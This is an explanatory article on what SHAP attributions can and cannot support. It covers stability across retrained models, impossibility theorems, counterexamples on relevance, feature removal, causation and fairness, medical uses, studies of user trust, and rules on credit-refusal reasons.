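The companion paper proposes a Feature Stability Index to show which features vary most. The index is the standard deviation of a feature's SHAP value across models, calculated for each case, averaged over all cases and divided by the feature's importance. The most important breast cancer features scored between 0.9 and 1.0, so for a typical patient, the SHAP value varied between models by almost as much as its average size. The paper treats a high index as a sign of correlation, but dividing by importance also raises the index for weak features. In simulated data with no correlation, irrelevant features averaged 0.91 and relevant ones 0.29.

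Marjolein Fokkema, Giorgio Spadaccini and Mark van de Wiel are developing RuleSHAP to compute Shapley values efficiently and quantify their uncertainty, according to RC Trust's *Making shapley values useful for scientific inference*. RuleSHAP uses rules from a tree ensemble, such as "age over 60 and high body mass index", as terms in a Bayesian regression. The regression gives a range of plausible weights for each term, which leads to a range of plausible Shapley values.

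*Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) applies RuleSHAP to systolic blood pressure in 10,000 participants of a health study. The plot gives every Shapley value a 95% interval, coloured grey if it contains zero and light blue if it does not. The 95% level applies to each interval separately, so among thousands of intervals some will exclude zero by chance. RuleSHAP is itself the prediction model, so it cannot add intervals to the SHAP values of an existing forest or neural network.

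### A procedure for checking a plot

An analyst with an ordinary forest, boosted model or perceptron can check a summary plot as follows:

1. Choose the held-out rows to explain and the background rows, and keep both fixed. List the pairs of features with a correlation above about 0.5 in either direction.
2. Retrain the model five times with different seeds and confirm that the accuracy is similar. By default, XGBoost uses all rows and features for every tree, and changing the seed then has no effect. The example code in *The Attribution Impossibility* keeps these defaults, so it would train 25 identical models. Either turn on row or feature sampling, if the real model uses it, or train each model on a random 80% of the rows.
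3. Compare the top features and the direction of their colours across the five plots. Five models can only reveal obvious problems. If 30% of models reverse a pair, all five will still agree about one time in six.
4. If the order changes, or if the exact order matters, train about 25 models. Average their SHAP values, compute Z for neighbouring features and give the same rank to those below 1.96.
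5. Return to the original model and draw several new background samples. If the ranking or the position of a row changes noticeably, use more background rows. For an approximate explainer, also repeat the calculation with the same background and new random seeds.
6. Publish the original model's plot if the aim is to explain that model, or the averaged plot if the aim is to describe what models of this kind tend to learn. In the caption, give the number of retrained models and background rows, and name the features whose order changed.

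## Conclusions that a SHAP value does not support

An analyst can draw unsupported conclusions from a SHAP summary plot even when the values are exact and the plot barely changes with retraining. The five below are common, and each has a small counterexample.

### "Changing this feature would change the prediction this way"

A positive SHAP value does not mean that the feature has a positive slope, even in a linear model. In a linear model, a reader can recover the slope by dividing the marginal SHAP value by the feature's value minus its average, but this does not work for more flexible models.

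A model with a single feature x shows why. The SHAP value of x is the model's output minus its average output over the background rows. Suppose half of those rows have x = 5 and half have x = 10, and the case to explain has x = 5. The three models below all output 5 for this case.

| Model | Output for x between 4 and 6 | Output at x = 10 | Base value | SHAP value at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
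| P | x (rising) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Q | 10 - x (falling) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| R | x (rising) | 9 | 7 | -2 |

P and Q have the same SHAP value, even though a small increase in x moves their outputs in opposite directions. P and R respond identically to that increase, but their SHAP values have opposite signs. The SHAP value depends on the model's output at x = 10, which does not determine how the model responds to small changes near x = 5.

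*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this problem into a general theorem. It considers a reader who uses the attributions for one case to choose between two descriptions of how the model responds to a feature near its current value, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies additivity and a narrow form of linearity. This form of linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Marginal SHAP and expected gradients have both properties. Conditional SHAP lacks the second when features are correlated, because it can credit a feature that the model ignores, so the theorem does not cover it.

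The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some background rows lie outside the range that the reader is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to follow any given pattern inside that range and a simple piecewise linear pattern outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Trees produce steps instead of slopes, so they don't meet it literally, but a tree can imitate P, Q and R with small steps.

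Let specificity be the reader's worst-case chance of being right when the first description is true, and sensitivity the worst-case chance when the second is true. Then, whatever rule the reader uses to interpret the attributions,

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin already achieves a total of 1 (0.5 + 0.5), as does always giving the same answer (1 + 0). The proof works like the table above. For any local pattern and any attribution, some model has both, however small the range, so we cannot use the attribution to rule out either description. The gradient does give the right answer for a sufficiently small change, because it depends only on the model's behaviour at that case.

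A worst-case theorem does not show how often the sign of a SHAP value misleads in practice. For the model f = ax² - x at x = 1, the slope is 2a - 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. If x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6 in the background data, the SHAP value is (a - 1) - 0.6a = 0.4a - 1, which is positive only when a is above 2.5. For every a between 0.5 and 2.5, the SHAP value is therefore negative although the output increases with x. If a follows a standard normal distribution, this happens about 30% of the time. For models of the form axⁿ - x, Bilodeau and colleagues put the share of wrong signs between 25% and 50% when x averages zero and xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1.

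They also trained ten small ReLU networks on each of five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the ages of abalone. For 20 test cases, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. In almost all the experiments, KernelSHAP values did about as well as guessing at predicting whether raising the feature would increase the output, or whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the case, sometimes did much better but also failed often.

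These results concern attributions for a single case. A summary plot of many cases with x between 4 and 6 would distinguish models P and Q, because their colours would run in opposite directions. In a model without interactions, a dependence plot of marginal SHAP values has exactly the same shape as the model's response wherever there are cases. With interactions, the plot shows at best a typical pattern, and the response for a particular person can go in the opposite direction.

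Changing a feature and running the model again is a simpler way to find out how a particular person's prediction depends on that feature. In a tree ensemble, the output can change only at the thresholds that the trees use for the feature, so testing one value in each interval that the thresholds create shows every prediction the model can give that person as the feature varies alone.

Testing a neural network by running it requires an assumption about how fast its output can change. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit of the feature, and the analyst wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 ever moves the output by 0.01. If it does, at least one of five runs at steps of 0.01 will give an output different from the original. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about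 20,000 random runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting a change of this size.

### "A larger value means the feature mattered more to this decision"

Exact SHAP values can also disagree with intuitive ideas of importance. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues published simple examples in 2020, as Bilodeau and colleagues note. A later series of papers makes this criticism more precise by defining importance in terms of logic.

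Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two yes/no features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Model output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | -0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four combinations are equally common, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree. The base value is 0.75. For the case (1, 1), the output is 1. The average output is also 1 if only x₁ is known, and (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25 if only x₂ is known. The SHAP values are

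- x₁: ½ × [(1 - 0.75) + (1 - 1.25)] = 0
- x₂: ½ × [(1.25 - 0.75) + (1 - 1)] = 0.25

x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, and as long as x₁ stays at 1, changing x₂ makes no difference, even though only x₂ has a nonzero SHAP value. The SHAP value of x₁ is zero because learning x₁ before x₂ raises the expected output by 0.25, learning it after x₂ lowers the expected output by 0.25, and SHAP averages the two changes.

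In the logical definition of relevance, a set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the case's values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without losing sufficiency. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. In the example, the only abductive explanation is {x₁}, so x₂ is irrelevant.

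Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, searched two decision trees from earlier publications for inputs where an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one. They found 151 among the 768 possible inputs (20%) of a tree that makes a medical diagnosis from nine features, and 82 among the 486 possible inputs (17%) of a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. These shares count every possible combination of values equally, so the share among real patients could be higher or lower. In five other classifiers, built from public datasets, this happened for between 11.5% and 33.3% of the tested inputs.

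*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that, for some classifiers, an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute SHAP value. This conflict between SHAP values and relevance can also occur without yes/no features or sudden jumps in the model's output. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous regression model in which the relevant feature gets a SHAP value of 0 and the irrelevant one gets 0.5.

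### Corrected scores and the "different question" objection

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the value function, not the Shapley formula. They keep the formula but set v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, v is 1 for {x₁} and {x₁, x₂} and 0 otherwise, so the corrected scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. For numerical outputs, the analyst chooses how large a change counts as a different prediction.

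One patient in the medical tree has two abductive explanations. Age and area of residence together guarantee the predicted class, and so do age and vomiting. The corrected scores depend on how often each feature completes a sufficient set across the six possible orders of the three features. Age does so in four orders, and area of residence and vomiting do so in one each.

| Feature | SHAP value | Relevant? | Corrected score |
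|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.357 | yes | 0.67 |
| Petechiae (small spots on the skin) | -0.143 | no | 0 |
| Vomiting | 0.045 | yes | 0.17 |
| Area of residence | 0.045 | yes | 0.17 |

Petechiae have a larger absolute SHAP value than two features that help guarantee the diagnosis. But the negative value shows that the patient's lack of petechiae counts against the predicted class, although the other features outweigh it. The corrected scores cannot show this because they are never negative. They also always add up to 1, so they do not explain how far the output is from the average.

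The main objection to the critique is that SHAP is designed to answer a different question. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) itself notes that SHAP averages the model's outputs for each set of known features, while an abductive explanation requires the prediction to stay the same. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that an irrelevant feature should still have no importance, because the smallest changes that alter a prediction never include it.

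Their reply is convincing if "important" means "helped to guarantee this decision". The SHAP value of 0.25 for x₂ is still correct as an account of averages, because knowing that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output. Létoffé and colleagues call for a reassessment of the most significant published conclusions that rely on SHAP. Their examples do not justify so broad a reassessment, because many studies report only how features shift a model's output on average. But a bank that tells an applicant "this feature decided your case" is claiming that the feature was sufficient for the decision, and SHAP values do not support that claim.

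The logical definition of relevance also has problems. It considers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones, and it counts a set of features as insufficient even if fixing their values gives the same prediction in 999 of 1,000 combinations. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no efficient algorithm is likely to compute scores that agree with this definition in every case.

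nuSHAP, a tool from *The Explanation Game* (2025), therefore approximates the corrected scores. It samples feature orders and, for complex models, checks sufficiency only against a sample of rows. If the sample consists of real rows with continuous features, hardly any other row matches the case exactly, so almost any set looks sufficient.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of the shap library on ten tabular datasets, giving both tools the same sampled rows. They measured the overlap between the two tools' top five features on a scale from 0 to 1, with more weight on the highest ranks. The average overlap ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the dataset and on whether they ranked features by SHAP value or by its absolute size. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the rankings, although the two tools agreed fairly well on the simplest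 datasets. Low overlap confirms that the tools measure different things, but it can't show which one an analyst should use.

### "A feature with near-zero mean absolute SHAP can be dropped"

Features at the bottom of a summary plot look unnecessary. However, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a feature can have a marginal SHAP value of exactly zero for every real case even though the model depends on it. Their main example has data that form a ring. Four cases are enough to produce the same effect:

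| x₁ | x₂ | Number of real cases | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The base value is 10. For the case (0, 0), marginal SHAP computes an average output of (9 + 13)/2 = 11 if only x₁ is known and (9 + 11 + 10 + 10)/4 = 10 if only x₂ is known. The SHAP values are

- x₁: ½ × [(11 - 10) + (9 - 10)] = 0
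- x₂: ½ × [(10 - 10) + (9 - 11)] = -1

For the case (1, 0), the SHAP values are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, and for the other two cases both are 0. The mean absolute SHAP value is therefore 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

Dropping x₁ would be a serious mistake because only x₁ distinguishes the two cases with x₂ = 0, which have outputs of 9 and 11. The analyst could drop x₂, the feature with all the credit, because x₁ alone determines the output of every real case. The values are misleading because marginal SHAP also uses the outputs of 13 and 7 for combinations that never occur, and these cancel the effect of x₁.

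Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of the values that the features take separately, including combinations that do not occur in the data, the model does not depend on that feature anywhere among those combinations. In the example, the case (0, 1) does not occur in the data, but explaining it gives x₁ a SHAP value of ½ × [(11 - 10) + (13 - 10)] = 2, which reveals that the model depends on x₁.

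In a small change to the usual procedure, the analyst shuffles each column of the data separately, uses the shuffled table both as background data and as the rows to explain, and then averages the absolute SHAP values. For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, if a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is at most ε, then some function that doesn't use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. A similar guarantee holds for KernelSHAP, with an added term for sampling error, even if it estimates the true SHAP values poorly.

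The guarantee is weak for realistic numbers. With 20 features and a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.001, the bound on the mean squared error is 0.4. A constant prediction of 0.5 already achieves 0.25 or less for any such model, so the bound gives no information. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.05 would require a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.000006. The bound also averages over shuffled rows, so the error on realistic cases can be much larger if they make up only a small share of those rows.

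In defence of current practice, the counterexamples need carefully chosen outputs for unrealistic inputs, and nothing in ordinary training favours an exact cancellation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that scientists are cautious about dropping features on the basis of SHAP values. Most of the published studies listed in their paper use mean absolute SHAP to choose features for closer analysis, such as the top 4 of 32 in a study of wastewater treatment.

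Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for eliminating features. The most direct way to check whether a feature can be removed is to retrain the model without it, using several seeds, and compare the accuracy on held-out data. Retraining also accounts for the fact that the new model can get the same information from other features, which the original model's SHAP values cannot show.

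### "The feature causes the outcome"

A SHAP value describes a model, and a model can predict well from features that have no effect on the outcome. Suppose smoking causes a lung disease, and smokers often carry lighters. Of 1,000 people, half smoke. The disease affects 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers, whether or not they carry a lighter. The dataset records who carries a lighter but not who smokes.

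| | People | Smokers among them | Cases of disease | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries a lighter | 500 | 400 | 85 | 17% |
| No lighter | 500 | 100 | 40 | 8% |

A model trained on these data correctly predicts a risk of 17% for people with lighters and 8% for everyone else. The base value is 12.5%, so carrying a lighter has a SHAP value of 4.5 percentage points. That value describes the model exactly, but if someone confiscated every lighter, the average prediction would fall to 8% while the actual share of people with the disease would stay at 12.5%.

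Recording smoking would solve the problem here, because the model could then use smoking instead of lighters. But analysts can rarely be sure that they have recorded every such common cause. Adding features can also hide a real cause. If salt raises the risk of stroke only by raising blood pressure, a model that includes blood pressure as a feature can predict stroke without using salt. If it does, marginal SHAP gives salt a value of zero, although eating less salt would lower the risk.

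Sarpong and Commey note that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state these assumptions and the data satisfy them even more rarely. Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that fixing the mathematical problems of Shapley-based importance creates a need for causal reasoning. Two variants of SHAP are designed to include causal knowledge in the calculation.

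Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which use the conditional value function but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. This gives up the symmetry property so that a cause gets the credit for what it implies about its effects. In 2020, Tom Heskes and colleagues introduced causal Shapley values, which change the value function instead. Their value function is the model's average output if someone set the known features to the case's values and the other features changed as a result.

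Both require the analyst to specify which features cause which. In the ten-person example, the person with both features had a score of 60, 29 points above the base value. If being over 60 (A) raises blood pressure (B), setting A to 1 also changes B, and the average output is 52, as in conditional SHAP. Setting B to 1 does not change anyone's age, so the average output is 35, as in marginal SHAP. Path-dependent TreeSHAP used the same outputs for the tree that tests A first, so the causal Shapley value of A is also 23. Other assumptions give other values:

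| Assumption | Causal, A | Causal, B | Asymmetric, A | Asymmetric, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 23 | 6 | 21 | 8 |
| B causes A | 9.5 | 19.5 | 10 | 19 |
| Something else causes both | 17 | 12 | 15.5 | 13.5 |

The model and the data are the same in every row. High blood pressure can't make anyone older, but the ten rows don't rule it out, so we have to learn that from another source. For many pairs of features, such as income and health, experts could defend more than one of these assumptions.

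Even with the right assumption, both variants explain the model's prediction, not the outcome. In the lighter example, setting "carries a lighter" to yes still raises the prediction to 17%, so the causal Shapley value remains 4.5 points. Estimating a lighter's effect on the disease requires an experiment or a causal analysis that adjusts for smoking. A summary plot can suggest which features are worth studying this way.

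### "A low value for a protected attribute shows that the model is fair"

Suppose a lender's model subtracts 20 points from the score of anyone who lives in a certain district, where 90% of applicants from one ethnic group and 10% from another live. The model does not use ethnicity, so the marginal SHAP value of ethnicity is zero for everyone. Yet the district penalty lowers the first group's scores by 18 points on average and the second group's by 2.

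A large SHAP value for ethnicity doesn't prove that a model is unfair either. If the lender adds 16 points for members of the first group, the two groups' average scores become equal. If the groups are the same size, ethnicity then has a SHAP value of 8 or -8 for every applicant. Whether this second model is fairer depends on the definition of fairness, which can't be derived from any attribution.

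Comparing the model's decisions across groups is more direct. Statistical parity requires equal approval rates across groups, and equalized odds requires equal error rates among people with the same true outcome. The analyst needs only the decisions, each person's group and, for equalized odds, the true outcomes.

A model can make the same decision about two people while weighing their attributes differently. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both but counts debt more heavily against one. Comparing SHAP values between similar applicants from different groups can help find such differences, which approval rates would not show.

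Failing to find a difference does not prove that the model is fair. Popoola and Sheppard argue that no method that explains a finished model from the outside can prove this, because fair reasoning is a causal property that observed data alone cannot establish. A developer can also build a model whose attributions are misleading, so an auditor should not rely on a SHAP plot that the developer supplies.

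## What people learn, and misread, from SHAP plots

SHAP values are most useful when they suggest something an analyst can check. Two medical studies used them this way, one to find faulty data and the other to simplify a model. Experiments on whether SHAP helps people make better decisions have been less encouraging.

### Finding faults in hospital records

In 2019 Lundberg and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict how long a hospital procedure would take. Their data covered 147,000 procedures over four years, with 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year and simulated its deployment over the next three.

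SHAP values can explain a model's error instead of its predictions. If a model predicts how long a hospital procedure will take, the hospital knows the true duration once the procedure is over, so the squared error can replace the model's output in the Shapley formula. A feature with a negative SHAP value then made the prediction more accurate, and a feature with a positive value made it less accurate.

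Suppose a procedure takes 100 minutes. A model starts from a background prediction of 60 minutes, then adds 20 for the operating room and 10 for general anaesthesia. If someone records the wrong room, the model subtracts 20 for the room instead of adding 20.

| Features known | Prediction, correct room | Squared error | Prediction, wrong room | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1,600 | 60 | 1,600 |
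| Room | 80 | 400 | 40 | 3,600 |
| Anaesthesia | 70 | 900 | 70 | 900 |
| Both | 90 | 100 | 50 | 2,500 |

With the correct room, the room's SHAP value is ½ × [(400 - 1,600) + (100 - 900)] = -1,000, and anaesthesia's is -500. With the wrong room, the room's value is 1,800 and anaesthesia's is -900, so the room now adds to the error. A plot of the room's SHAP values over time would show when this began.

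To test the idea, Lundberg and colleagues deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 in the last third of the data. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but the plot for room 6 clearly showed when it started.

They also found two problems they had not planted. The values for general anaesthesia spiked soon after the simulated deployment began, and they traced the spike to a temporary configuration fault in the hospital's electronic records that nobody had noticed. A feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, reduced the error at first but gradually began to increase it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long a treatment for the disorder took.

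These two discoveries are stronger evidence than the swapped rooms, where the researchers knew which plot to look at. However, the researchers used old data and did not report how many false alarms a hospital would get if it monitored all 2,185 features. The method also requires the true outcome, which is known within hours for a procedure but only after years for long-term mortality. An ordinary summary plot would probably not have revealed any of the three problems, because it shows neither the error nor the date of each case.

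### Simplifying a model of falls

Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) used SHAP to improve a Cox model, a standard regression for the time until an event. They had health records of 220,341 people aged 50 or older in Lothian, Scotland, of whom 8,489 had a fall or related injury within a year. They trained a random survival forest, which is a random forest adapted to time-to-event data, and used its SHAP values to decide which features to drop from the Cox model and where to add nonlinear terms or interactions.

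The procedure removed 15 of the 59 candidate features. It added curves for age, frailty, body mass index and area deprivation, and let the effect of age depend on four other features, including stroke and osteoporosis.

The concordance index rose from 0.715 to 0.719. This index is the probability that, when one of two patients is known to have fallen first, the model gave that patient the higher risk. The new model ordered about four more pairs in every 1,000 correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.001 to 0.007, so the gain is probably real, but it is unlikely to change many clinical decisions. The number of parameters fell only from 73 to 70.

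SHAP made a bigger difference when they started with all 409 available features:

| Cox model | Parameters | Concordance | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 409 features | 423 | 0.713 | 0.846 |
| After SHAP-guided changes | 129 | 0.722 | 0.952 |

The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predicted risks are too extreme. The full model was overfitted, so removing features by some other method might have helped too. Still, using SHAP to choose features reduced the model to a third of its size without losing accuracy. Yan and Tsaftaris also tested the new Cox model on held-out patients, so their conclusion does not depend on the SHAP ranking being right.

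### More confidence, but no better decisions

In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues reported that data scientists over-trusted and misused interpretability tools, including SHAP, and that few could accurately describe the tools' charts. Later studies have tested whether explanations help people who work with a model make better decisions.

The most detailed comparison is *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), in which 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets on subjects such as fraud, credit and maternal health. In a total of 3,735 reviews, they decided whether each case was a risk and reported how confident they were. They always saw the model's score. In some reviews they also saw a bar chart of Shapley values, computed with one of eight versions of the method, and a short text based on the chart.

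No version reliably improved accuracy, but several increased confidence. The table gives odds ratios for accuracy and confidence for five versions, each compared with seeing the score alone. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a confidence ratio of 1.58 means the odds of reporting higher confidence rose by 58%. The last column shows how often the study's fast approximation picked the same most important feature as a long KernelSHAP run.

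| How the method fills in hidden features | Accuracy | Confidence | Correct top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| From background rows (marginal SHAP) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 80% |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 82% |
| From the average row | 1.05 | 1.49 | 83% |
| From similar rows (conditional SHAP) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 63% |
| From altered cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 53% |

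The two versions that raised people's confidence most also used the approximations that most often got the top feature wrong, so confidence is a poor sign that an explanation is correct.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Their evidence is weaker for marginal SHAP, because its 11% increase in confidence is well within the margin of error. The study found no benefit in accuracy, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful one. If people made the right decision 80% of the time without an explanation, the 95% interval for their accuracy with the version that had an odds ratio of 1.19 would run from about 77% to 87%.

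Explanations in words can have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made predictions about census and student data with an AI model's help. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also read an explanation that a language model wrote in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who read the neutral explanation followed the model significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction, while extreme persuasion seemed to put people off.

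Following a model more often improves people's decisions only if the model is usually right when they would have been wrong, so the choice of task matters. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) had people predict which university students would drop out, with help from a model and its SHAP values. People got just under 70% of the cases right, but even simple models got over 95%. Anyone could have done well by copying such a model's answers and ignoring the explanation, so the researchers limited the model's training until it was only about as accurate as people.

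### Liking an explanation and understanding it

Many studies of SHAP in medicine ask for opinions instead of measuring decisions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that combined SHAP with text from a language model. Eleven agreed the report increased trust in the model's prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey did not test whether they could tell correct predictions from wrong ones, which doctors need to do before trusting a prediction.

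In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), healthcare professionals rated a model's recommendation alone and then with an explanation. The explanation did not significantly change their satisfaction, trust or sense of understanding how the model worked. Most had already responded positively to the recommendation alone, and less experienced staff found it more helpful.

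Regular use of SHAP explanations at work is also weak evidence that people understand them. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations of their work schedules, and that nurses who viewed them more were more satisfied (correlation 0.456). The paper acknowledges that satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look, and nobody tested whether the nurses read the feature rankings correctly.

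*A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* describes a tool for patients with the nerve disease ALS and concludes that clinicians did not understand SHAP values well enough without a spoken explanation.

The format of an explanation may matter more than the method that produced it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested SHAP and a simpler method, Occlusion-1, on members of the public and medical students, presenting each method's explanations as charts or as text. Participants reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1, but most of this difference came from a preference for text over charts. Occlusion-1 hides one feature at a time, so it gives neither input of "1 OR 1" any credit, because hiding either one leaves the output unchanged. People can evidently prefer a method that misses such effects if its output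 is easier to read.

Clinicians also want to know what would change a prediction, which SHAP values do not show. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with cardiovascular staff, most of whom considered SHAP excellent for a quick overview. Eight wanted to combine several types of explanation, such as SHAP with counterfactuals, which show how a patient's data would have to differ for the model to give another result.

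Most of these studies used explanations of single cases. They do not show how often readers of a summary plot mistake a red dot for a harmful effect or a wide row for a cause.

### How published papers use the plots

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME, 94% of which used SHAP. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues checked whether each study treated the explanation as evidence about the real outcome instead of the model's prediction. They had people and a language model classify the studies, then settled any disagreements.

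This problem appeared in 42.5% of the papers. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other 125. A typical example is the claim that positive SHAP values show that a variable has a "facilitative effect" on the outcome. Some of the criticized statements are not causal and claim only that people with high SHAP values are more likely to have the outcome, which can be true but needs to be checked against the outcome itself.

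To see how often such claims would be wrong, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets in which they knew the true relationships. They trained a model on each and changed one feature at a time to see whether its SHAP value moved in the same direction as the true outcome. They also compared the model's feature ranking with the true one. The explanations often looked right on average, but even when the model predicted well, some were badly wrong, mainly because features were correlated.

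When the same features mattered in equally accurate models, the models' explanations were more likely to match the true relationships. Retraining a model to test a plot's stability therefore also helps an analyst judge how far to trust the plot as a guide to the data. All the models can still share the same misleading feature, like the lighters in the lung disease example, so agreement is not proof. Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them.

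*CLE-SH* (Kim, Lee and Seo, 2024) reviewed biomedical papers from one week in April 2024. Of the 33 they could read, 28 had a summary plot but only six had a dependence plot. Most papers therefore could not show whether mixed colours in a summary plot came from a curved effect or an interaction.

Most papers that left features out of the plot showed a round number such as 10, 15 or 20, without giving a reason. The shap library's default limits are 10 and 20, so papers showing those numbers may have kept the default. Kim and colleagues offer a package that looks for a cutoff where neighbouring features in the ranking differ significantly in mean absolute SHAP. By default, this cutoff also falls between 10 and 20 features. The test uses the SHAP values of one model, so it can't show whether the ranking would stay the same if the model were retrained.

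*Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 77 studies and found that many did not fully define their features or give the reasoning behind their explanations. If a paper lists "antibiotics" without saying whether patients received them before or after the infection began, readers can't tell whether the feature could help predict an infection or only reflects its treatment.

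*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of research on sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported some form of explanation, most often SHAP. These studies usually gave an overall ranking of features, and few connected the ranking to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* (2025) argues that readers can hardly avoid treating explanations as causal. Doctors may then trust a poor model because its explanation confirms what they believe, or reject a good one because its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. The paper recommends basing trust on validation and on studies of whether a model improves medical decisions. This is sound advice for deciding whether to use a model, but following it would not have uncovered the fault in the hospital's records, because the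 overall error there looked normal.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons for the decision if they ask. Lenders that use complex models can rank an applicant's features by SHAP value and report those that lowered the score most.

The ranking depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose a linear model adds 1 point for every $1,000 of income and 4 points for every year of credit history. It rejects an applicant who earns $40,000 and has five years of history.

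| | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of approved applicants | SHAP value against all | SHAP value against approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | -10 | -30 |
| Credit history | 5 years | 10 years | 11 years | -20 | -24 |

When a loan applicant is rejected, the main reason according to SHAP values can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Here it is a short credit history if the comparison is with all applicants, but low income if it is with approved applicants only. Both sets of values are exact, so the lender has to choose a comparison and be able to defend it. Comparing with approved applicants seems closer to what a rejected person wants to know, which is how they differed from the people who got a loan. But neither comparison shows that earning more would have led to approval. Retraining a complex model can also change the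 main reason.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, gave guidance on how this duty applies to credit decisions based on complex algorithms. CFPB (2023) added that lenders that use AI may not pick reasons from a sample checklist when these do not accurately or specifically describe the real ones.

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a law firm's summary, reports that the withdrawal covered several documents on credit refusals based on AI. This removed the regulator's interpretation of the Act, but the Act still requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

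In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports. A SHAP value can show that a model relies on rent history, but not whether rent history stands in for race.

From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require a different kind of explanation. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct errors. Banks can list the data without SHAP, and a full list lets applicants find mistakes even in features with small SHAP values. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*,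 2026).

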